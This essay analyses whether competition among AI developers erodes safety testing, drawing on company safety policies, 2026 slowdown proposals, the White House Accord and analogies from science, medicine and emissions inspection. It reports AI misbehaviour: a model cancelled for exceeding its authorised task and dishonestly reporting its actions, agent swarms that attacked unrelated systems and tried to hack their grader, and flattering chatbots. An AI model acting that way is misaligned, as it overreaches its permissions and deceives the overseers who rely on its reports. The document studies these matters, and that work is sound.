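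But the eight people also told the Financial Times that testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources. Automation might explain the drop in resources, but if they were right about thoroughness, OpenAI was doing less to find dangers as its models became more capable. When Obsolete, a newsletter about AI, asked about the report, OpenAI's spokesperson referred it to the new framework. The framework sets out what OpenAI intends to test, so it isn't evidence of how long OpenAI spent testing any particular model.

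### The "code red" of December 2025

On December 1, 2025, after Google released Gemini 3, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cited unnamed people who said he was moving resources to ChatGPT and delaying work on advertising and autonomous agents. According to Sun (2025), The Verge reported four days later that OpenAI had moved up the release of its next model, GPT-5.2, from later in the month to December 9.

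The model came out on December 11. Kahn (2025) writes in *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind* that Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters the model was not a direct result of the code red. Simo and The Verge could both be right, because ten days is far too short to build a model but enough time to change its launch date.

In this case, a rival's release clearly changed a developer's priorities, and probably its timetable, but none of these reports describes a cut in safety testing. OpenAI could have launched GPT-5.2 early without losing any tests if it had finished testing by December 1, but it would have had to shorten or skip any tests scheduled for the following two weeks. The code red may have reduced some risks for a while, since autonomous agents can do more damage without supervision than a chatbot can.

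### Rules that depend on rivals

The companies' own policies contain the strongest evidence that competition weakens safety commitments. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, allowed it to deploy a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "medium" or lower. The April 2025 version replaced those risk levels and added a clause that allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI argues that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, which would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve.

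OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets conditions on using the clause. The company would first "rigorously confirm" that the situation had changed. It must also announce the adjustment, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

That last condition is weaker than it looks if several developers apply it separately. Suppose a careless developer's model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster, and four careful developers each have a model with a 1% chance, which would rise to 3% with weaker safeguards. If the risks are independent, the overall chance of a disaster is 13.5%. If one careful developer lowers its safeguards, the overall chance rises to 15.3%, an increase that developer might consider small. If all four do, it rises to 20.3%.

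The requirement that a developer stay more protective than its rival limits the damage more. Two developers that both follow it can't keep undercutting each other, because each would have to remain safer than the other. But it still lets a careful developer lower its protections to just above those of the most careless one.

OpenAI's advisers can also take rivals into account without using this clause. When they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, they consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models, among other factors. The framework doesn't require a special announcement when they do this, so outsiders may not learn how much a rival's conduct influenced an ordinary release.

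The same revision removed persuasion, including political manipulation, from the risks that the framework covers. OpenAI said that persuasion didn't meet its definition of severe harm and needed solutions across society (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). A company can loosen a safety rule during a race for reasons that have little to do with competition.

In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind recommends its safeguards to the whole industry and warns that its own adoption of them may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. The company reasons that one developer's precautions do much less good if the others don't take them.

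### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic made the most explicit change. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger protection against misuse and theft for any model that reached certain dangerous capabilities. If the company couldn't provide that protection or equally good interim measures, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training any equally capable model until its security was good enough.

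A footnote already allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones, because the extra risk from Anthropic's models would be small. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. An Anthropic employee who worked on the 2026 revision stresses in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always warned it might drop key commitments if others didn't make similar ones. Readers could easily miss this warning. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, for example, describes the original policy simply as a commitment to pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready.

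In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect that February, the exception became the starting point. Anthropic separated what it would do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and wrote of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It now promises to delay only in some situations. For AI capable enough to double the pace of AI progress, its promises are roughly these:

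| | All close rivals can show they are careful | Some rival is careless, or nobody can tell |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic clearly ahead** | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety | Delay until it can make a strong case for safety |
| **Close race** | Delay until it is at least as careful as they are | No promise to delay |

Anthropic has not promised to pause in a close race against a careless rival, where the models predict the greatest pressure to cut safety. The July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company would "strongly consider" pausing in cases its promise doesn't cover, but doesn't oblige it to.

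Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. It conceded that this had not happened yet and that it was preparing for the possibility. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company's press statement also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

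In a longer explanation, Anthropic (2026) gave reasons besides competition. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a threshold. For biological weapons, the models passed most of the quick tests, but slower laboratory studies were inconclusive and took so long that stronger models were available before the studies ended. The US government had also turned against regulation. And some of the security measures the old policy implied for future models might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. A company with no rivals would still have had the testing and security problems, so competition explains only part of the change.

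The new policy also doesn't show that Anthropic reduced its safety work. The company promised to maintain or improve its protections against chemical and biological weapons, and it added regular public reports on risk, with outside review in some cases. If it relies heavily on the risks rivals pose to justify going ahead, it must publish a comparison with those rivals and get explicit approval from its board and from the trust that oversees the company. Unlike an unconditional promise, a conditional one can also give rivals a reason to improve their safeguards, because doing so can trigger Anthropic's promise to match them.

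### Models that companies held back

OpenAI and Anthropic have also accepted delays that the simplest version of the race argument wouldn't predict. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error), and hadn't announced when it would resume. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company now considered its original framework obsolete for models that can hack autonomously. In May, OpenAI had still described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. After finding its rules inadequate, OpenAI stopped and wrote stricter ones, even though it had close rivals.

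OpenAI then held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October 2026 in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). In late September it confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests of whether it stayed within its authorised task and whether it reported its actions honestly (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). The evidence that OpenAI held the model back is better than the evidence for any of the hurried launches, because it comes from a named employee with the company's backing.

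Cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost OpenAI fairly little. The company had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before the cancellation, as Gangwar notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (2026). It therefore still had new products to sell, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An agent that exceeds its instructions and misreports what it has done is also a bad product, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to cancel it as well as a safety reason. A harder test of whether OpenAI would put safety ahead of sales would be a model that customers loved and that was dangerous mainly to other people.

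In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) credits OpenAI for scrapping the model but objects that a private company shouldn't make that decision. The objection also matters for the race argument, because a company that can shelve a model on its own authority can also release the next one when a rival gets closer.

Anthropic's restraint in November 2026 looks more expensive. Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It also delayed its next big training run, which a later section covers. By the earlier rough estimate, a one-month delay to a new model could cost Anthropic about $2.6 billion in revenue over three months. But Anthropic can still use a new model in its own research after its 14-day wait, so it loses sales but keeps most of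 the model's value for building the next one.

Employees argue about these decisions too. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and has since spoken to current employees about his research. He told Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, that AI companies have a "continuous process of conflicted feelings and internal discussion" about whether to stop. He spoke under his own name, but he is a critic who no longer works at an AI company, and his account doesn't concern any particular model. Internal objections have had mixed results. Google launched Bard despite its reviewers' warnings. OpenAI released GPT-4o despite the complaints, but promised to allow more time for testing in future.

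### Other reasons for haste

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in May 2024 if Google had not existed. It might have tested GPT-4o for a month, or it might have kept the same launch date, because companies without close rivals also set deadlines, announce products too early and underestimate how long tests take.

Rushed safety testing can be mistaken for a result of competition when it has another cause. Anthropic's first safety policy required a full round of tests every three months, and the company later found that this schedule pushed teams to prioritise frequent tests over thorough ones. One round was three days late because staff were improving it, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed" work, according to its list of changes to the policy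 (Anthropic, 2026).

Deadlines can also lead a company to adjust the standard instead of the tests. In May 2025, the same month it first activated its stronger safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. The company said that theft by such people contributed little to the dangers in question. That may be correct, and the timing alone doesn't show whether Anthropic changed its mind about the threat or needed an easier standard to meet its launch date.

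Investors are another source of pressure. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at enormous valuations, which they would have to justify with better and better models. Part of this pressure comes from competition, because investors compare the companies with each other. But even a monopolist with expensive data centres would want to start earning money from them.

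The public record also overrepresents unusual cases. Employees who think a launch was reckless have a reason to talk to journalists, and companies have a reason to announce when they hold back a model. Hardly anyone reports a test that ran as planned and found nothing. The number of known cases on each side is therefore a poor guide to how often developers cut safety work.

### What data would settle it

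The most useful data would be a log of each model's tests, showing how much time the company planned to spend, how much it spent, and when it changed the plan. Researchers could then see whether testing got shorter after a rival's surprise launch. They would need to measure the amount of testing as well as its length, because automated tests can do more in less time. They would also need to separate major new models from small updates, and to include cancelled models, because records of releases alone would leave out cases like GPT-6.1 Astra, where testing stopped the launch.

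Suppose testing times for similar models have a standard deviation of ten days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-day cut, researchers would need about 16 releases that followed a rival's surprise launch and 16 that didn't. Detecting a five-day cut would take about 63 of each. No single company has released that many major models, but several companies together might have released enough to detect a ten-day cut.

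Even then, a company might have cut only the least useful days of testing. Researchers would also need to count the serious faults each company found after release that its planned tests would probably have caught. A rise in these faults after rivals' launches would be strong evidence that competition was making AI less safe, while shorter tests with no rise would mean the companies had become more efficient.

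OpenAI could publish its testing schedule for GPT-5.2 from November 30, 2025, the day before the code red, alongside a list of the tests it had completed when it launched the model on December 11. It should already have the records for this comparison.

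## Competition and safety in other fields

AI companies keep their testing schedules private, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a rival's launch shortens the tests. Structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, deposit each finished structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with the date they collected their data. The archive also scores how well each structure fits the evidence. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to measure how racing affects the quality of scientific work.

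### Races to solve proteins

Hill and Stein studied 20,434 proteins whose structures nobody had deposited before. Their quality index combines how detailed the data are, how well the model fits data that the scientist had set aside, and how many bond angles are implausible. They used each protein's predicted citations as a proxy for competition, because they couldn't observe how much competition each scientist feared and the most promising proteins should attract the most rivals. They based the predictions on facts available beforehand, such as the organism the protein came from and how many papers about it already existed.

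More promising proteins did attract more races, though not by a huge margin. Hill and Stein count a race whenever a second team had deposited its own structure before the first team's became public. About 6% of the least promising proteins (the 10th percentile) were in a race, and the figure was 3.8 percentage points higher for the most promising (the 90th percentile). Scientists finished the most promising proteins about two and a half months sooner, and the quality of their structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. Careless scientists choosing popular topics can't explain the result, because the same laboratory head also did worse work on promising proteins than on others.

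Promising proteins might simply be harder to solve. Hill and Stein therefore compared ordinary scientists with structural-genomics groups, which governments fund to map as many proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only 19% of their structures, against 83% for everyone else, so they have much less reason to race. The table compares the most promising proteins with the least promising:

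| | Time spent | Quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary scientists | 2.5 months less | 0.65 lower |
| Structural-genomics groups | 1.8 months more | 0.26 lower |
| Difference | 4.3 months | 0.39 |

If difficulty lowers quality equally for both, the last row is the effect of competition. That effect would move a typical structure from the 50th percentile of quality to about the 35th. Hill and Stein consider this a conservative estimate, since structural-genomics groups may also race a little.

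Scientists who turned out to be in an actual race finished about five months sooner than others, but the quality of their work was almost the same, which fits poorly with the idea that competition lowers quality. Hill and Stein attribute this to noise in the measure, because scientists respond to the rivals they fear, and many of those rivals never appear. That is plausible, but the same measure did show the difference in time. Hill and Stein did find lower quality when they used human proteins, which are in more demand, as a proxy for competition. This works only if human proteins don't differ from others in some other way that affects quality.

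In an experiment, they also asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some, at random, that another team was almost certainly working on it. Those scientists planned to spend 11 months on the project instead of 17, but their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, fell by only 3.4%. Results from scientists in nine other fields were mostly in the same direction. People may describe themselves as more careful than they are, but planned time fell much more than planned checks, which suggests that AI safety work shouldn't be judged by the length of the tests alone.

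Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost these races got 21% fewer citations, which is far from winner-take-all. Structural biologists once had a custom that limited racing. If a team had crystallised a protein, others usually let that team finish the work without competing. The custom became too hard to enforce as the field grew and unsolved proteins ran short.

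Other scientists eventually repaired most of the damage by solving the same proteins again, which Hill and Stein estimate cost $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion in total. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average. A developer can also correct many faults in an AI system after release, but correction comes too late if a fault has already caused a catastrophe.

### Hasty approvals and lenient inspectors

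Drug regulators also hurry, even though they have no competitors. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays. In data from the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than double the average for any other month, according to the Cato Institute's publication of the same title. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines caused significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths than other drugs for the same type of disease. Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA rush to meet drug approval deadlines doubles adverse patient effects* reported about twice as many adverse effects for American drugs approved just before the deadlines between 1980 and 2016.

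Officials might leave the most difficult decisions until the end of the year, in which case some of the harm attributed to haste would be due to the drugs themselves. If the link between haste and harm is causal, it supports one step of the race argument, that hurried checking lets real harm through.

Most American states leave emissions tests to private businesses, which compete for drivers' custom. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Inspectors with more competitors nearby passed cars at higher rates, and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. The link between competition and pass rates is a correlation, but the risk of losing customers gives inspectors a reason to be lenient. Leniency suits drivers, because they want to pass and other people breathe nearly all of the extra pollution.

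Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that linked fiercer competition among carmakers to more cheating on emissions. The research used data more reliable than laboratory tests, which Volkswagen's cars could detect.

### English hospitals

England has introduced competition between public hospitals twice, with nearly opposite results. In the 1990s, hospitals could negotiate prices with the bodies that bought care for patients, and nobody published how good that care was. Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2003), in *Competition and Quality*, compared hospitals that had many others within 30 minutes' drive with hospitals that had few. More people died after heart attacks in the competitive areas, and the gap was widest around 1995, when competition peaked. Over the decade, these extra deaths more than cancelled the gains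 from better medical technology. Waiting times fell in competitive areas, though. Propper explains in *Competition, Incentives and the English NHS* that buyers could see waiting times and cared about them, so hospitals shortened waits at the expense of things nobody measured.

The second reform took effect in 2006. This time the government fixed the prices for planned treatment, much more information about quality was public, and doctors had to offer patients a choice of at least five hospitals. Researchers again made use of hospitals with no neighbours, which such a reform hardly affects. Afterwards, heart-attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher in the hospitals facing the most competition than in those facing the least, with no detectable increase in spending, according to the American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016). *Does Hospital Competition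 Save Lives?* (Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues, 2011) also found that deaths fell faster in competitive areas.

People having a heart attack don't compare hospitals first, so the published data probably didn't improve their care by guiding their choice. Propper points to a study in which competition improved management, which could help every patient, including those who never chose a hospital. The second reform also let successful hospitals keep their surpluses, so several incentives changed at once.

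Not all care improved. Gravelle, Siciliani and Moscelli (2020) found in *Hospital competition and quality for non-emergency patients in the English NHS* that after the same reform, hospitals with more rivals got worse at hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer for them. The fixed prices probably didn't cover the cost of these operations, so hospitals had no financial reason to attract more patients.

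### What competition rewards

These studies suggest that competition pushes sellers toward whatever buyers notice and will pay for:

| | What buyers could judge | Who bore the harm | Where competition was stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals, 1990s | Waiting times | Patients | Shorter waits, more heart-attack deaths |
| Hospitals after 2006 | Waiting times and some measures of quality | Patients | Fewer heart-attack deaths, worse hip and knee surgery |
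| Emissions tests | Whether the car passed | The public | More lenient tests |
| Protein structures | Quality scores | Later researchers | Faster and worse work |

Scientists rush their work on protein structures, even though anyone can look up the structures' quality scores, because being first earns more credit. Publishing the results of AI safety tests might therefore change little unless customers, investors or governments act on them.

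Customers do act on some faults in AI systems. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days of releasing it, after users complained that the model flattered them.

But customers can also want a product's faults. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people missed the older model's warmth that the company quickly brought the model back for paying users. A chatbot that agrees with its users can keep them for the same reason that a lenient inspector keeps drivers. Customers may also have no complaint when the harm falls on outsiders, as when someone uses a model to write malware.

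### Who would pay to prevent a catastrophe

Suppose extra tests would cost a developer $100 million and lower the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by one in ten thousand. On average that prevents $1 billion of harm, so the tests are worth ten times their cost. If the developer has 100 million customers, it would have to charge each of them $1 more. But the benefit is spread over about eight billion people, so each customer's share is about 12 cents. Even a customer who understood the risk would be better off buying from a rival that skipped the tests and hoping that everyone else paid for safety.

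Liability could replace the missing customers, but only up to the value of what the company owns. If a developer is worth $1.2 trillion, roughly Anthropic's value in late 2026, its shareholders can't lose more than that, however large the damage. The same reduction in risk is then worth at most $120 million to them, so they would still pay for the $100 million tests, but not for tests costing $500 million, though these would also be well worth it for the world. Even the $120 million assumes a court could establish whose AI caused the catastrophe.

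Courts are better suited to harm with an identifiable victim. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of a mother's lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed. Her 14-year-old son had killed himself after forming an attachment to one of its chatbots. That November, the company stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. In January 2026, it and Google, which the mother had also sued, agreed to settle.

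In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT sued OpenAI over his death. They allege that OpenAI compressed the safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death, but it introduced parental controls the following month.

These cases suggest that lawsuits and the publicity around them can make AI companies change a product, at least when the victims are children and the conversations survive as evidence. But this process is slow. Character.AI's restriction came 21 months after the boy's death, and a frontier developer can release several new models in that time.

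### Whether safety sells

Amodei's evidence for a "race to the top" is that rivals became interested in Anthropic's practices after losing recruits over them. This could well happen where skilled researchers are scarce and care about safety, even if customers don't. But the evidence is one executive's account of private conversations, and it doesn't show that rivals adopted the practices.

The written safety policies are a better-documented case. Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published comparable ones within eight months. Governments were also asking for such policies, so the market was not the only pressure on the companies. All three companies later had similar exceptions for cases where a rival is careless.

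Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer, and its quarterly revenue overtook OpenAI's in 2026. Customers may have been paying for caution, or they may simply have preferred its models for writing code. Reliability probably does sell, because a business that hands work to an AI agent bears the losses from the agent's mistakes. That gives a developer a reason to make models that follow instructions, which helps with some dangers, but little reason to stop customers from giving harmful instructions.

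Customers also forgive serious failures. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public posts. Less than a week later, the US Defense Department, one of the world's largest buyers, announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million. The department had presumably been negotiating for some time, but it gave similar contracts to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, so it treated xAI much like the other developers despite the posts.

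A fair test of whether safety helps sell AI models would compare two models of equal ability and price, one with much better evidence that it is safe. Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to hold back new frontier models until its misuse filters improve is fairly close to such a test for business customers. It would count against the idea that safety helps sales if they left for rivals with newer models, but staying may only mean that their current models are good enough.

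## Attempts to slow down together in 2026

A company that holds back a model on its own risks losing customers to rivals that don't. From September 2026, the heads of several American AI companies argued for slowing down together, which they called "pacing". Their proposals, and what the companies did about them by early December, came closer than any earlier effort to a real test of the models of mutual restraint.

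### Amodei's first essay

On September 12, Amodei set out a plan for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that he was persuaded because AI had been speeding up AI research since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the grader that evaluated them. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Researchers can learn much more from today's models about what can go wrong, and he believes an extra year or two to work on them could greatly reduce the danger.

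The plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Banking regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks in the same way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

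Anthropic committed to the evaluators regardless of what its rivals did. Evaluators can check whether a promise to slow down is kept, but the slowdown itself would come from agreements between companies and between governments, which Anthropic can't make alone.

Altman and Musk backed the call the same day, Murphy (2026) reported in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*. But public support is easy to give, and any rival gains if Anthropic slows down first.

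### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who agree to limit what they produce can break antitrust law, even if their reasons are good. Amodei acknowledged in the essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Six days later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman thought safety work did not need to wait for one.

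A company may legally slow down because it sees a rival slowing down, as long as each decides for itself. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model keep pace with each other this way, but they all know where the safety threshold is. Real companies would have to settle where it is, and doing so in a private meeting creates the legal risk. If Congress set the threshold, the companies would be obeying a law rather than making an agreement with each other.

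### The White House Accord

On September 29, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and deployment, a separate internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out safety standards.

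The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with the companies rather than regulate them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Amodei signed the Accord but called it only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

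In early December, the White House gave the companies until December 31 to set up their internal teams and hire auditors, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they have a common standard.

An audit changes a developer's incentive only if the developer loses something when the result is bad. Suppose a developer gains $100 million by skipping a month of tests, and an auditor would notice 80% of the time. The developer will still skip the tests unless detection costs it more than $125 million. The Accord might achieve that detection rate, but it leaves the penalty to the company's board, investors and customers. An auditor with the power to block a release would be much more effective, because a developer that skipped its tests could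 not sell the model until it had run them. None of the Accord's four layers gives the auditor that power or limits how fast a company may go.

On the day of the signing, OpenAI launched a range of more autonomous products, including a personal assistant. Basu reports that Altman also said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". The delay would spare the company some pressure from investors, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the time.

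### Six weeks and fourteen days

Amodei published a second essay on November 30, proposing five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a waiting period before a new model can help build better ones, and some means of slowing frontier AI development.

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Amodei discusses two ways to slow AI development. The government could cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or block the training and deployment of more capable models until safeguards catch up. Amodei prefers the second because it rewards developers for making AI safer, whereas a cap holds back careful and careless developers alike.

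Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, prefers the cap. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, he supports giving the government the power to block models, but thinks using it would involve contested judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is immature. Inspectors can at least measure computing power. Under Amodei's approach, companies would compete to pass a safety test. This is better than competing to skip the test only if an unsafe model is unlikely to pass it.

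Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. To improve its security and alignment work, it delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that he might extend it. Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to safety projects, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Fudenberg and Koh's model leaves out the safety work that slowing down makes possible.

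The training delay is separate from Anthropic's pause in releasing finished models and from its 14-day wait. During that wait, Anthropic won't use a new model that "advances the frontier" for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes the wait as experimental.

The six-week delay sounds like the larger step, but Lifland reports that in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. He thinks that is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's research doesn't stop during the delay, so its staff can probably put methods they discover in December into a training run that starts in January. A waiting period applies to every new model, and it interrupts the process by which one model helps to build the next. The group's median estimates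 for the two waiting periods are:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, kept up throughout the takeoff | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The figures for the longer period are based on the generous assumptions that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is wide. The AI Futures Project also wants a much longer slowdown than Anthropic does, so it was likely to find six weeks inadequate.

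Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Commercially it is, since six weeks is half of a three-month lead, but a delay that hurts a company can still give the rest of the world very little time.

### Limits measured by perplexity

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made their own proposal on the day of Amodei's second essay. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they want AI companies to agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence may become, with safeguards in place before each increase. In its statement, OpenAI also defends competition on the grounds that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. On this view, companies would keep racing between one limit and the next.

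A limit needs a yardstick. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂, … *p*ₙ to the *n* tokens that actually come next, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)/*n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

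For example, a model that gives two successive tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4. It is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and models that predict better after pretraining tend to be more capable.

Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss is a convenient measure because it is a single number that companies already track.

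On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable, developers can easily game it, and it would push them toward more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining, so it doesn't affect pretraining loss. If two developers both stop at a perplexity of 4 and one then spends ten times as much as the other on reinforcement learning, both have kept their promise, but the one that spent more may have a far more capable model. English hospitals had a similar problem in the 1990s, when they competed on waiting times.

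A common limit also requires a common text, because any model predicts some texts better than others. The figures OpenAI published in *Perplexity and Intelligence* measure how well its models predict its own code, which other companies presumably can't use. Pachocki's "other measurements" could fill some of these gaps. Anthropic suggests three in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of a company's AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. These are closer to what the public needs to know, but harder to define, and outsiders can't observe them.

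### Whether anyone followed

The models differ on whether rivals will follow if one developer slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect them to, if the slowdown is convincing, while in Gan's main example rivals respond only to a large slowdown. If Gan is right, a slowdown of 2 or 3 days gives rivals little reason to respond.

So far, the companies have matched each other's openness more readily than each other's restraint. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve within two weeks of OpenAI publishing its own, and wrote that he was "responding in kind". The companies may also have followed each other in accepting outside checks. On September 12, Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, and by the end of the month five other companies had promised to hire auditors. But the White House arranged the Accord after a series of alarming security failures, and might well have asked for auditors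 without Anthropic's example.

There is less evidence of companies matching each other's slowdowns. Between the two essays, OpenAI shelved one model because of its test results and released others. By December 5, it was too early to tell whether any rival would respond to Anthropic's training delay by delaying its own training.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that when Anthropic builds at the front of the field to influence others, its example encourages them to race to superintelligence as well as to be cautious. He thinks this is a bad trade-off if Anthropic's own standards are inadequate, especially since a company can also set an example from second place. Amodei agrees that it can, but thinks the example would be less powerful.

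### What rivals still can't see

Anthropic now has evaluators from METR and two other organisations working inside the company, and they may be able to check its 14-day wait independently. Rivals can't see Anthropic's progress, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden progress can make restraint unstable.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far evaluators can help. METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which a worried rival would want to know. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, with the stated purpose of removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That was a good reason, since publishing the evidence might have sped up the race, but it leaves rivals to take METR's word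 for what it saw.

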